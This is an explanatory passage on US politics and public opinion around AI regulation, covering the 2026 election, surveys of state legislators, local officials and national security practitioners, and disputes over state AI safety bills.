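After Democrats won both houses of Congress, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis by the news site Transformer, judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favoured safety did well. This suggests that supporting AI safety did candidates little harm. It doesn't show that the issue won them votes, because campaign groups choose their races and a national swing can help their candidates win.

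Public support can matter even when an issue has low salience. A candidate who backs independent safety standards agrees with 86% of Americans and offends few people. But low salience also lets a politician oppose the standards without losing many votes.

### Do officials share the public's worry?

State legislators in both parties were already concerned about AI several years ago. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, describes a survey of 129 legislators in 44 states from late 2021 and early 2022. Of those surveyed, 65% preferred to start regulating AI immediately rather than wait. Given a choice between saying that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern and saying that they would not be too difficult to address, 73% chose the first.

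Concern was similar among Democratic (76%) and Republican (70%) legislators, but they wanted different remedies. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred less formal oversight, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself. The survey included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the margin of error on a difference between the parties is roughly 16 to 18 points. The 29-point gap over formal regulation is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the survey could have missed a moderate difference in concern. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

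Jacobson and colleagues also studied how legislators voted. In 2019, Illinois passed a bill with bipartisan support that required employers to tell job applicants when they used AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by AI in insurance passed on a party-line vote. Shared concern about AI was enough to pass mild rules, but bipartisan support weakened when a bill demanded more of businesses or touched on an issue that already divided the parties.

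Researchers surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in spring 2023, after it. Democrats were more supportive of AI regulation than Republicans, but Republicans became more supportive between the two surveys.

Neither survey asked mainly about loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, did so in a survey of 111 national security practitioners and policymakers that ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that over half put the risk of losing control of AI, with potentially catastrophic results, at or above the level they considered acceptable. That includes people who thought the risk was just acceptable, so the share who found it too high may be below half.

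The respondents included former under secretaries, retired military officers and serving government staff, and 93% had worked on AI policy. However, they were not a random sample of officials. Tkeshelashvili (2026) notes in *AI and the Future of National Security* that the institute ran the project with support from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. People already worried about the subject may have been more willing to answer seventy questions about it.

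*Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by state AI committees with academic research on AI risks and finds that the reports consistently emphasise benefits over risks, although they call for balanced governance. Some committees may emphasise benefits because they hope to attract investment, even if their members are worried.

In 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have restricted the states' power to regulate AI, which matched majority opinion. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that 17 Republican governors had opposed the provision, along with state legislators and attorneys general from both parties. The senators may have been responding to the governors, or defending the states' powers in general, rather than following the public.

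At other times, officials resist AI safety policy. In 2026, the White House told Republican lawmakers in Utah that a state AI safety bill was "unfixable". The bill required developers of the most advanced AI to publish their plans for preventing harm to children and the public. The Institute for Family Studies, which had polled more than 500 Utah voters, argued that voters did not share the White House's view. President Trump also opposed slowing AI development because he feared that China would gain an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI, but a president risks little by being unpopular on an issue that few voters put first.
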